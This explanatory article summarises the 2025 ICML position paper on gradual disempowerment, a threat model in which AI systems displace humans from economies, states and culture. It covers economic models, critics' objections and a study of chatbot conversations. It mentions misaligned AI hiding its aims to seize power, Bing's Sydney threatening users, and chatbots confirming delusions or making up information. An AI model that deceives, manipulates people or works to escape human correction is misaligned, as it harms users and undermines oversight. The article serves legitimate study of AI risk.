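# The ICML 2025 Position Paper on Gradual Disempowerment

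## The paper and its argument

Gradual disempowerment is one proposed way that humanity could lose control of its future to artificial intelligence (AI), even if no AI rebels or seizes power. In this scenario, AI systems take over, role by role, the work and decisions that people now contribute to economies, cultures and states. Human influence over all three slowly shrinks until people can no longer win it back.

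*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* is the main statement of the idea. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published it in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), volume 267 of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, pages 81678–81688. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

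The paper has six authors, and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group led the work. Jan Kulveit is a researcher at Charles University's Center for Theoretical Studies. David Duvenaud teaches computer science and statistics at the University of Toronto. Deger Turan is chief executive of Metaculus, a forecasting platform. David Krueger is a machine learning researcher who co-wrote a second position paper that year, on causal inference. Raymond Douglas and Nora Ammann have organised workshops on gradual disempowerment with Kulveit and Duvenaud.

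### A position paper in two versions

In a position paper, researchers argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment or a new method. ICML introduced a separate track for such papers in 2024, as Wagstaff (2023) announced in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*. For the 2025 round, ICML told reviewers to ask mainly whether a position was compelling and deserved more exposure among machine learning researchers, even if they disagreed with it. Acceptance therefore means that reviewers found the argument worth discussing, and is no evidence that they believed it. The paper appears among the ordinary posters in dblp's listing of the track, *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), below twelve papers selected for talks and twelve "spotlight" posters.

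*Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, a longer version of the paper, appeared online in January 2025. ICML's deadline for full papers was 30 January, so the two texts date from about the same weeks, and the conference paper appears to condense the longer version more than rethink it. Some of the differences come from ICML's rules, which limited papers to eight pages, excluding references, and required a title that began with "Position:" and stated the paper's position. The title therefore changed from the name of a topic to a full sentence that makes a more confident claim.

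The two abstracts make the same argument in nearly the same words. In the January abstract, dependence on people aligns institutions with human "interests", and in the July abstract the word is "preferences". The change is probably minor, since the July text uses "interests" freely elsewhere, but the words do differ in meaning, because a person may want to keep scrolling through a feed that does them no good. The July abstract also makes one step of the argument less conditional. In the January version, AI pursues unwanted outcomes "to the extent that" institutions already reward them, while the July version assumes that some misalignment exists and that AI may amplify it.

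ICML also asked for a lay summary, and the one for *Position* repeats the opening summary of the January version almost word for word. The January version contains the detailed argument, which goes system by system.

ICML required every position paper that year to include an "Alternative Views" section answering at least one serious opposing position. The lay summary addresses two objections. The first is that new technology has usually left people better off. The summary accepts this but attributes it to thriving economies, states and cultures having always needed people, a condition that AI could remove. If that explanation is right, two centuries of rising living standards cannot settle what happens once people are no longer needed; otherwise, the record counts heavily against the paper's argument. The second objection is that people would notice their loss of power and act together to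 stop it. The summary answers "not necessarily", because companies that gain from replacing people can use their wealth to sway governments and public opinion.

### The terms

Kulveit and colleagues use "societal system" to mean a large structure, such as an economy, a state or a culture, that people act on and that shapes their lives in turn. AI researchers normally call an AI system aligned when it behaves as its developers or users intend, and misaligned when it does not. The paper extends the term to societal systems, calling them aligned to the degree that they produce what people want.

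Two things keep a social system aligned with human interests. Explicit alignment comes from people steering the system through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting. Implicit alignment comes from the system's need for human labour and thought to function, which pulls it towards those interests.

In the coffee trade, a customer who dislikes how one chain treats its growers can buy from another, which is an example of explicit alignment. But most of what ties the trade to human welfare is unintended. Coffee arrives only if growers, lorry drivers and baristas are paid, fed and kept reasonably healthy, and they spend their wages on things they want, which gives other firms a reason to make those things. If machines grew, shipped and poured the coffee, customers could still switch chains, but the trade would no longer depend on keeping workers healthy or give them wages to spend.

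Disempowerment can also be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. They drink better coffee than before, but their spending is such a small part of the economy that it hardly affects what is produced. Economists would look for an early sign of this in the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. They can't afford the coffee, or perhaps even the land to grow food on, because something else can pay more for it.

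### The six claims

On the website for the longer version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the argument as six claims. Some describe the world as it is, others make predictions, and several do both.

1. Societal systems are at present "fairly aligned": broadly, they reward and produce outcomes that people want. Nothing makes this automatic. The first half is an observation about the present.
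2. Explicit human action and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought are what maintain this alignment. This too concerns the present, but it is an explanation, which is harder to check than an observation. The authors concede that the role of reliance is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence".
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, people will be less able to align them by either means, and outcomes may drift away from what people want. This is a prediction, and a conditional one.
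4. Where systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people do. The bad incentives are an observation. What AI will do with them is a prediction.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the rest. Money already buys influence over regulation, which can bring in more money. That the effect will compound as AI spreads is a prediction.
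6. If several systems drift together, people would likely end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive. This is a prediction, and the one that makes the risk existential.

The claim about the present is the easiest to defend. Wars and pollution are exceptions, but humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under these systems. The paper acknowledges that states have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide. It argues that even those states needed people, which left people some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI does the work instead, people could lose that influence, and systems could survive without meeting their basic needs. Even in the past, this protection was limited, because a state's need for people in general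 did not protect the particular people it chose to kill.

The argument depends mostly on the step from the explanation to the first prediction. If votes, laws and property rights can by themselves keep institutions serving what humans want, losing the implicit pull would matter much less. The authors think that the explicit levers would weaken too. This is plainly right for strikes, since a strike by workers whom nobody needs threatens no one. Votes are a harder case, because the law gives a vote force whether or not the voter is useful. Why a government would keep honouring that law is a question about how states work.

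The lay summary goes further than the six claims require by stating that alignment has been stable "only because of the necessity of human participation". On a milder reading, deliberate control also contributes to this stability and might be strengthened to contribute more. If the necessity of human participation is the only reason, it is difficult to see what strengthening deliberate control could achieve.

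"Gradual Disempowerment" gives a brief argument for how lost influence could end in extinction. Human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources, and people with no influence would have no way to keep that share. Because the loss would be global and permanent, no unaffected society would remain to reverse it.

### How this differs from a takeover

Work on existential risk from AI has mostly dealt with two dangers. In one, people deliberately misuse AI, for example to mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons. In the other, a misaligned AI system acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage over humanity, possibly after hiding its aims. Much safety work responds to these scenarios, including efforts to make AI systems honest and to test new models for dangerous abilities.

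In gradual disempowerment, AI systems may do exactly what their owners ask. It involves no sudden jump in AI capability and no coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, sketches how this might go. A financial firm adopts AI traders that beat human ones, and its rivals copy it. Politicians win elections with AI advisers. So far, everyone who adopted the technology has gained by it. Later, a corporate board tries to change course against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better business strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the AI running key services well enough to change it. No system in this story deceives anyone, so a test for deception would find nothing. For this reason, the position paper argues that aligning individual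 AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient.

"Gradual Disempowerment" warns of more than power concentration, in which a few people keep control and the rest lose it. Some companies and governments would gain power early on, so concentration could be a stage in the process. But the same competition affects those at the top, and the paper argues that anyone who resists handing over decisions to AI eventually loses their place to someone who does not.

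The paper gives no probability or date for disempowerment. Its wording is mostly conditional. The process "could" lead to an irreversible loss, and the sixth claim uses "likely" only on the assumption that the systems have already drifted. The blurb for an interview with Duvenaud on the 80,000 Hours podcast is less careful, stating that AI able to do all human work "inevitably" disempowers humanity.

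### Where the idea came from and how far it has travelled

Researchers had described slow forms of AI catastrophe before this paper. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described institutions using machine learning to pursue whatever they can easily measure, until people can no longer correct the course. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 taxonomy of society-scale risks from AI included harms caused by many developers and companies acting separately, with no single party responsible. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished decisive risks, where one overwhelming event does the damage, from accumulative ones, where smaller disruptions wear a society down until it can no longer recover. Kulveit and colleagues centre their account on why institutions served people in the first place.

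Even the name "gradual disempowerment" had a close precedent in *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024), which appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, nearly a year before the January version of the paper. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) credits the paper with coining the term.

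80,000 Hours now lists gradual disempowerment among the problems people might build a career on, but it marks the profile "exploratory" and says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. Its main advice is to do more research.

Four of the authors, Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit, also held a workshop in the week of the conference on what a stable civilisation might look like after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Schaeffer (2025), who took notes at the event, placed it at ICML in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. It was probably not on the official programme, because it took place on 14 July, with support from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, and ICML scheduled its own workshops for 18 and 19 July. The speakers disagreed, and one talk directly rebutted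 the one before it. In their *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, the organisers were pessimistic about the state of planning and wrote that the best plan on offer still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

The organisers scheduled a second workshop in San Diego for 3 December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* invited applications for a third, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, with political economy among its themes.

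General news coverage followed on 19 October 2026, when CBS News published Shaun Raviv's article *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, in which one researcher calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". A day later, Landymore covered the story for the technology site Futurism. He quoted Jay Chooi, head of a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, who had told CBS that the scenario was at "the very top of my list" of worries. Landymore ties the idea to students who let chatbots think for them and to a hiker stranded after following an AI's route. These examples involve individuals relying too much on a tool, whereas the mechanism in the paper works through institutions. Even people who had never used a chatbot could lose their influence if employers and governments no longer needed them.

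## How people could lose economic influence

### Earning and spending

Employers need people to do the work and to buy what it produces. In the January version, Kulveit and colleagues report that in the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The two figures overlap because GDP can be counted as either income or spending. Much consumer spending comes out of wages.

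Before AI, machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work that the machines couldn't do. A calculator does the sum, for example, but a person still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI may come to do both, and so replace human thought in general. Workers who lost one kind of mental work would then have to compete with AI for the next. Wages would fall, and without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, people's spending power would fall too.

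People could also lose influence over money they still have. Firms can leave hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers to AI, and shoppers can buy whatever it recommends. So far, people have delegated only a small part of these choices.

### Why firms would hand over the work

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures, including competition and scalability, that would push firms towards AI even if their managers preferred to keep people. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, a firm that has a person check every decision will lose ground to rivals that don't. A firm can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night, while a human expert takes years to train. Investors therefore have a reason to favour businesses that depend less on people.

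Gaps in governance add to the pressure to replace people with AI. Human work is subject to minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, while AI has few equivalent costs. When a person and an AI system do a job equally well, this difference can lead an employer to choose AI. A legislature could narrow the gap by taxing AI work, but it could do little about how cheap AI is to copy.

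The last pressure is reduced investment in human skills. A student who expects AI to do most translation in ten years has less reason to learn a language, and a translation agency has less reason to train her. Good translators then become scarce, which makes the agency more dependent on AI. The expectation alone can start this cycle before AI is good enough to do the work.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

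The January version has a graph of wages rising for a while and then collapsing before AI can do every task. The idea comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* by Korinek and Suh (2024), which models an economy moving toward full automation.

Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs for each. People can do every task, while machines can do those below a complexity threshold that keeps rising. Production needs every kind of task, and doing more of one kind cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

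Suppose that machines grow, roast and ship coffee but only people can pour it. Beans are plentiful, and the number of baristas limits how much coffee can be sold, so their pay rises. But as machines take over more work elsewhere, displaced workers look for jobs as baristas, until baristas are no longer scarce.

In the model, this turning point depends on the ratio of capital (machines, computers and buildings) to labour. Labour stays scarce, and earns more per unit than capital, as long as K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With equal amounts of capital and labour, labour stops being scarce when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, this happens at about 91%. Past the turning point, some people work at tasks that machines can also do, so a unit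 of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

The formula for output becomes simple if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, is 0.5, the value in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Setting general productivity and the amount of labour to 1, output is Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²), and the wage is Y² × (1 − Φ)². With ten units of capital, the formulas give these results:

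| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation pushes wages up by raising output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Here wages rise until machines can do about 70% of tasks, then fall. They have lost almost all their gains by the time machines can do about 90%. The labour share falls from the start, even while wages are rising.

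These figures assume a fixed amount of capital. In practice, automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and labour becomes scarcer again relative to capital. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated this from a starting labour share of 66%. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

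Workers fare better in two of their scenarios. If machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never run out, wages and output both keep growing, with output rising about 2% a year. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek stresses that the outcome depends on how complex human tasks are and how fast AI improves. The collapse in the paper's graph therefore depends on the assumption that human work has a limit and that machines will reach it soon. A society could also reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people, and wages could keep rising if there were enough of these jobs.

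The model has a single household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household still collects the income from the machines and ends up richer than before. A collapse in wages takes away people's economic influence only if the income from capital goes to someone or something else.

### Who would receive the income

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled how AI could speed up economic growth, objects to the economic argument on the grounds that people own the capital today and by default would keep it. If AI systems are property, they earn no wages, and all the money that used to pay workers goes to human owners. The owners would not need to be shrewd, because they could have AI invest for them, as long as it did not work against their interests.

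Davidson also considers what would happen if AI systems earned wages. Companies can quickly make more computing power and run more copies of these systems, so competition among the copies could drive their pay down to the cost of running them. Human income from capital would then far exceed AI income. If AI pay stayed high, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

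He also doesn't see why competition would lead to AI systems owning capital. An owner can let AI run a business without supervision, compete as hard as anyone, and still own it. The four pressures give firms reasons to hand over work and decisions, but no obvious reason to hand over their shares. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", but they say little about how this would become common.

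Davidson accepts that most people could lose economic power. Only a minority own much capital, and without wages the rest would have little income of their own. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on the economist Philip Trammell's Substack, explains why unequal ownership matters more as labour loses its value. Two firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots, but that hardly affects inequality, because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. Capital has historically brought in 20–40% of income in developed countries. If capital brought in nearly all income, its owners would have nearly all of it. Davidson considers this a real danger, but classes it as power concentration, because some people would still be in charge. He suggests that a government could prevent much of the concentration by giving everyone money from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend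 only the returns.

Suppose an economy has an income of 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital, and AI then takes over all the work. If AI systems are property, people still receive all 100, although much of it goes to different people. If AI systems can own money and keep the 60, people receive 40. If the government taxes that 60 at 50% and pays out the proceeds, people receive 70. The first case depends on the law treating AI as property. The second requires AI systems to have property rights and to earn more than they cost to run, and the third also requires a government that is willing and able to collect the tax and share it.

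### Whether owners would keep their share

All three cases describe a single point in time, and a group that owns most of an economy today can own little of it a century later. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this argument before the paper appeared, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). When the Industrial Revolution began, landed aristocracies held most of the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had at most a minor role, and in many countries they lost their position peacefully.

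Millidge gives several reasons why landowners lost economic influence. The most valuable capital changed from land to factories and railways, and newcomers built most of the new businesses. Landowners could not buy a share of every new business, just as investors today cannot buy a share of every start-up. They also could not tell how much a factory would earn on a given site, so they could not charge its builder the full value of the land. Even where landowners owned the new firms, managers knew far more about the business than shareholders did. AI managers would widen that gap because they would work faster than people and in unfamiliar industries.

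Small losses also compound. If newcomers take 1% of the original owners' share in every round of growth, the owners have half their original share left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents have historically kept less than half of the value in each round. If they lost half each time, they would have an eighth of their original share left after three rounds.

The same thing can happen when both sides are growing. Suppose that people steer 80 units of capital, which grow by 5% a year, and do not steer another 20, which grow by 10%. The two are equal when 80 × 1.05^t = 20 × 1.10^t, which gives t = ln 4 / ln(1.10/1.05), or about 30 years. By then the capital that people steer has more than quadrupled, to about 346 units, but its share of the total has fallen from 80% to half, which would be relative disempowerment. After 60 years it is worth about 1,494 units and makes up a fifth of the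 total.

The example assumes a gap in growth rates that lasts for decades. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises an argument that assumes the opposite, that everyone would earn the same return if they all had equally good AI investment advice. The split would then stay at 80 to 20 indefinitely. A tax could have the same effect, since taking half of a 10% return leaves 5%.

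The meaning of "steering" capital also matters. Davidson's owner, who lets AI run a business unsupervised, still has legal title to it. The business belongs with the 80 units if the AI faithfully serves the owner's wishes, but with the 20 if the AI pursues something else and the owner can't tell. One reader of the essay's later cross-post on the forum LessWrong similarly argued that with well-aligned AI, people would probably keep most of the capital. It would be as if the aristocrats had commanded loyal industrialists and workers in proportion to their wealth.

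Other readers disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average, and another replied that this overlooks the families who lost everything, such as the French royals. The larger difference is that aristocrats lost out to other people, who had a legal right to own what they built, which AI systems lack today. Millidge also sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that act for themselves, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or gradual increases in autonomy. His view on this is closer to Davidson's than his essay's title suggests.

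Newcomers have also beaten the rich because talent is hard to buy. *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the rocket company Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX, had much more money for most of its history and employs almost as many people, yet has achieved far less. If the best available talent were an AI system that anyone could rent, the rich could easily buy it, and established owners would be harder to overtake than the aristocrats were.

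Millidge expects most people to live better than they do now even as their share shrinks. He points out that a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. But a shrinking share is more dangerous where supply is fixed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable while entertainment is almost free. Firms might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. This would be absolute disempowerment. Korinek and Suh's model gives the worry some support. When they add a fixed resource such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even with slow automation, and labour stops being scarce after 25. People who already owned enough land would not have to bid for it, so much would depend on how widespread land ownership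 was beforehand.

### What the labour share shows so far

US employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, as International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If that trend continues, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

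The paper's 60% and the 49.6% figure measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that the labour share has fallen. Gross domestic income is in theory equal to GDP, so the main difference is whose earnings they count. The 49.6% covers only employees, while the paper's figure comes from the Penn World Table, an international database that also estimates how much the self-employed earn from their work.

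A third measure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), includes an estimate for the self-employed but leaves out farms, government, nonprofits and households. It was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In September, the bureau had reported 52.8% for the second quarter, also a record low at the time, but it later revised its earlier data upward. Because of such revisions, small quarterly changes mean little. Still, the employee-only share and the business-sector share are both at or near record lows, so the decline is unlikely to be due to how one measure is defined.

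It is much less clear whether AI caused the decline. The share fell because profits grew faster than pay, which was still rising. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay outside farming rose 4.5% over the year, or 1.0% after inflation, and total hours worked rose 0.2%. Output per hour rose 2.1%, close to the average of 2.2% a year since 1947. If AI were already replacing workers across the economy, hours would probably be falling and output per hour rising unusually fast.

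The falling labour share also has older explanations. In *Owning the Future*, the British think tank IPPR attributes the fall in most advanced economies to global integration, technological change and political choices about tax and regulation. In *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (2026), the journalist Nileena Sunil lists automation, globalisation and weaker unions. AI could lower the share without replacing any workers, if companies that sell chips and computing power make large enough profits.

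In Korinek and Suh's model, labour's share of income can fall for a long time while wages are still rising. The current figures are therefore consistent with the early stage of this process, but they fit the older explanations equally well. The evidence for the paper's mechanism would be stronger if labour's share fell fastest in the industries that use the most AI and people also worked fewer hours there.

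## How states and culture could stop depending on people

### Taxes, security forces and the law

Most states rely largely on taxes on what people earn and spend, so governments would lose much of their income if wages collapsed. A government that impoverishes its people also damages its own finances, and Kulveit and colleagues see this dependence as one reason states serve their citizens. A government that wants productive taxpayers has a motive to pay for schools and hospitals, and people who pay tax expect a say in how the government spends it. If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI companies could fund the state instead. A tax boycott would then cost the government little, and the government would lose a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated.

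Governments also rely on people to enforce their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, when Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could stop worrying about whether soldiers would fire on a crowd. Developers could train such systems to refuse unlawful orders, and the systems might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts do. But whoever controlled the training would decide which orders counted as unlawful. One change could also alter every copy at once, whereas a ruler has to win over thousands of people to make an army obey.

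The legal system needs legislators and their staff to write statutes, judges to interpret them, and police officers and clerks to carry them out. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, while formally still making the decisions. An official who finds a rule cruel can apply it leniently, leak it or resign, but an automated office will resist only if someone designed it to. Citizens would struggle to challenge a ruling if neither they nor the judge could follow the reasoning behind it.

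Davidson is less worried about this. He argues that well-aligned AI could write and apply laws better than people do, and that every citizen could have an AI system to represent their political interests. Such systems would help people cope with complicated laws but would not give the government a reason to listen to them.

The same three dependencies help explain why governments honour the laws that make election results binding. Officials count the ballots, judges rule on disputes, and soldiers refuse to keep a defeated president in office. If AI systems under the president's control did these jobs, an election would constrain the president much less. The president might still respect the result out of conviction, or because other powerful people insisted on it, but automation would make both reasons easier to ignore.

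### What oil-rich states show

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as a historical analogy because such states seem to answer less to their citizens. The usual explanation is that oil money lets rulers cut taxes and spend more on public services and favours, so fewer people demand a say and rulers can buy off more challengers.

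One experiment supports part of this explanation. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes Paler's 2013 study of 1,863 villagers in Indonesia's Blora district. A "taxation" treatment led villagers to monitor public officials more closely, while a "windfall" treatment did not.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect on whole countries. Many studies had found that oil-rich dictatorships were less likely to become democracies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil countries may differ from others in lasting ways that also make democracy less likely, so they compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. As Andersen and Ross (2014) recount in *The Big Oil Change*, they graphed 53 countries that relied on natural resources.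 In 8, democracy scores tended to be lower when resource income was higher. In 19 the two rose together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo's statistical model of 163 countries also showed no sign of a resource curse.

Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Most of the data came from years when oil hardly mattered. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also took much of the profit until a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts governments' share at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974.

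When they allowed oil's effect on democracy to change around 1980, it turned negative. A simple count gave a similar result. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Oil states also became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but they fell further behind other countries, so looking only at oil states hides the effect.

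The estimated effect is fairly small. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. The drop is 4.7 points if the break is set at 1984 instead of 1980. They think these figures understate the effect, because oil seems to matter mainly in autocracies and the model averages autocracies and democracies together. They also say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change.

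Evidence from countries whose oil is running out supports the same conclusion. *Declining oil production leads to more democratic governments* reports that 15 years after oil production peaks, democracy scores have risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend, mainly in countries whose production peaked after 1980. In his 2015 review, Ross, himself a party to the dispute, called the evidence on autocracies strong and cited a meta-analysis of 29 studies. The economist Cassidy still described the wider question of whether resources help or hinder development as "largely unresolved". It is hard to settle partly because a country's politics affects how much oil it looks for and extracts.

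If Andersen and Ross are right, oil protected autocrats only once their governments controlled the money. It would then matter a great deal whether income from AI went to the state or to private companies that the state had to bargain with.

The kind of state that received the money would also matter, because strong institutions can evidently survive a large income that does not come from taxing citizens. Ross finds mixed evidence on whether oil weakens existing democracies, and Norway is a well-known case where it did not. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth* points out that Norway was a full democracy long before it found oil, and that its central bank manages the oil fund with some independence from politicians.

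But Norway's government still needs its people. It employs a larger share of them in public administration than any other member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Statistics Norway's *Comparing tax burden and public spending between countries*. It also still taxes what they buy. The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2024* shows Norway's taxes on goods and services rising from 455 billion to 483 billion kroner in a year, though their share of tax revenue fell from 25% to 19% because other revenue grew much faster. Norway therefore shows what can happen when a democracy has another source of money but still relies on human soldiers, judges and teachers, whom AI could also replace.

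The same difference makes oil-rich autocracies an imperfect guide. Ross mentions research suggesting that their rulers spend more on the military to keep it loyal, which they might not need to do with automated forces. Many of these rulers also spend generously on their citizens, who can live well while having little say, which would be relative disempowerment. But if this spending is partly meant to prevent revolt, a ruler with automated police would have less reason to continue it.

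### How culture could change without human hosts

Culture, meaning shared beliefs, customs, stories and art, depends on people to come up with new versions of ideas, adopt some of them and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a process of evolution in which ideas compete for human hosts. An idea that ruins its hosts tends to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

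This protection has large gaps, because evolution weeds out only those ideas that hurt their own followers badly enough and soon enough. Smoking spread around the world even though it kills people, because smokers have decades to pass on the habit before they die. Ideas that mainly harm outsiders, such as justifications for slavery, can also spread widely.

AI could weaken even this limited protection. The printing press made ideas easier to copy, but people still wrote the books and chose which ones to read. Now language models write stories, recommendation systems select what people see, and chatbots pass on ideas in conversation. AI systems are also trained on text written by other AI systems. An idea could therefore spread because AI systems readily pass it on, regardless of its effect on people. Davidson accepts this part of the argument, noting that a movement in favour of human extinction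 would no longer lose out by killing the people who produce its message.

Faster change makes the problem worse, because people often learn that a custom is harmful by watching what happens to those who follow it. Suppose the harm takes 20 years to show. If customs change every 50 years, people have time to learn from the results, but if customs change every two years, they will have changed ten times before anyone knows how the first one turned out.

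Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the internal name for the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Sydney told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him, and it threatened some other users. People posted the conversations online, and later models learned from them. Some of those models could imitate Sydney's personality after the chatbot itself was gone, though no company had planned this.

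This is weak evidence for the larger claim. People shared the conversations because they found them funny or alarming, so people were still selecting what spread. A model that imitates Sydney on request is doing much the same as one that imitates Hamlet. A better example would be a trait that spread because AI systems selected it, and kept spreading even though it hurt people.

Davidson mainly objects that people would still be the audience. AI might produce most culture, but if people have most of the money, producers will have to offer what people want. He acknowledges that some products, including TikTok, already exploit psychological weaknesses, but he expects the people who fall for them to do visibly badly and lose status and influence. He thinks those who choose things that help them flourish will do well, and that others, including later generations, will copy them. Even culture that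 AI systems make for each other would face some of this pressure, because people would prefer to deal with AI systems that are good for them.

Davidson's argument requires that people keep their money, which depends on who owns the capital. People must also be able to tell who is flourishing, which seems plausible when one person neglects their friends for a video feed, but less so when everyone suffers the same loss. If a whole country gradually stops caring about politics, for example, there may be no politically engaged people left to copy. Finally, people must come to prefer what is good for them over what pleases them now. Davidson does not consider his argument conclusive, and he sets aside the possibility that AI is misaligned.

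### What chatbot conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people notice when AI leads them astray. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

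The study defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not truly their own, or act against their values. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

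A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures the potential for these distortions. It separately counts conversations with signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

| Potential distortion | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.048% |
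| Value judgement | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each distortion. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human raters' ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because "severe" and "moderate" count as close, so the percentages are rough.

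Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

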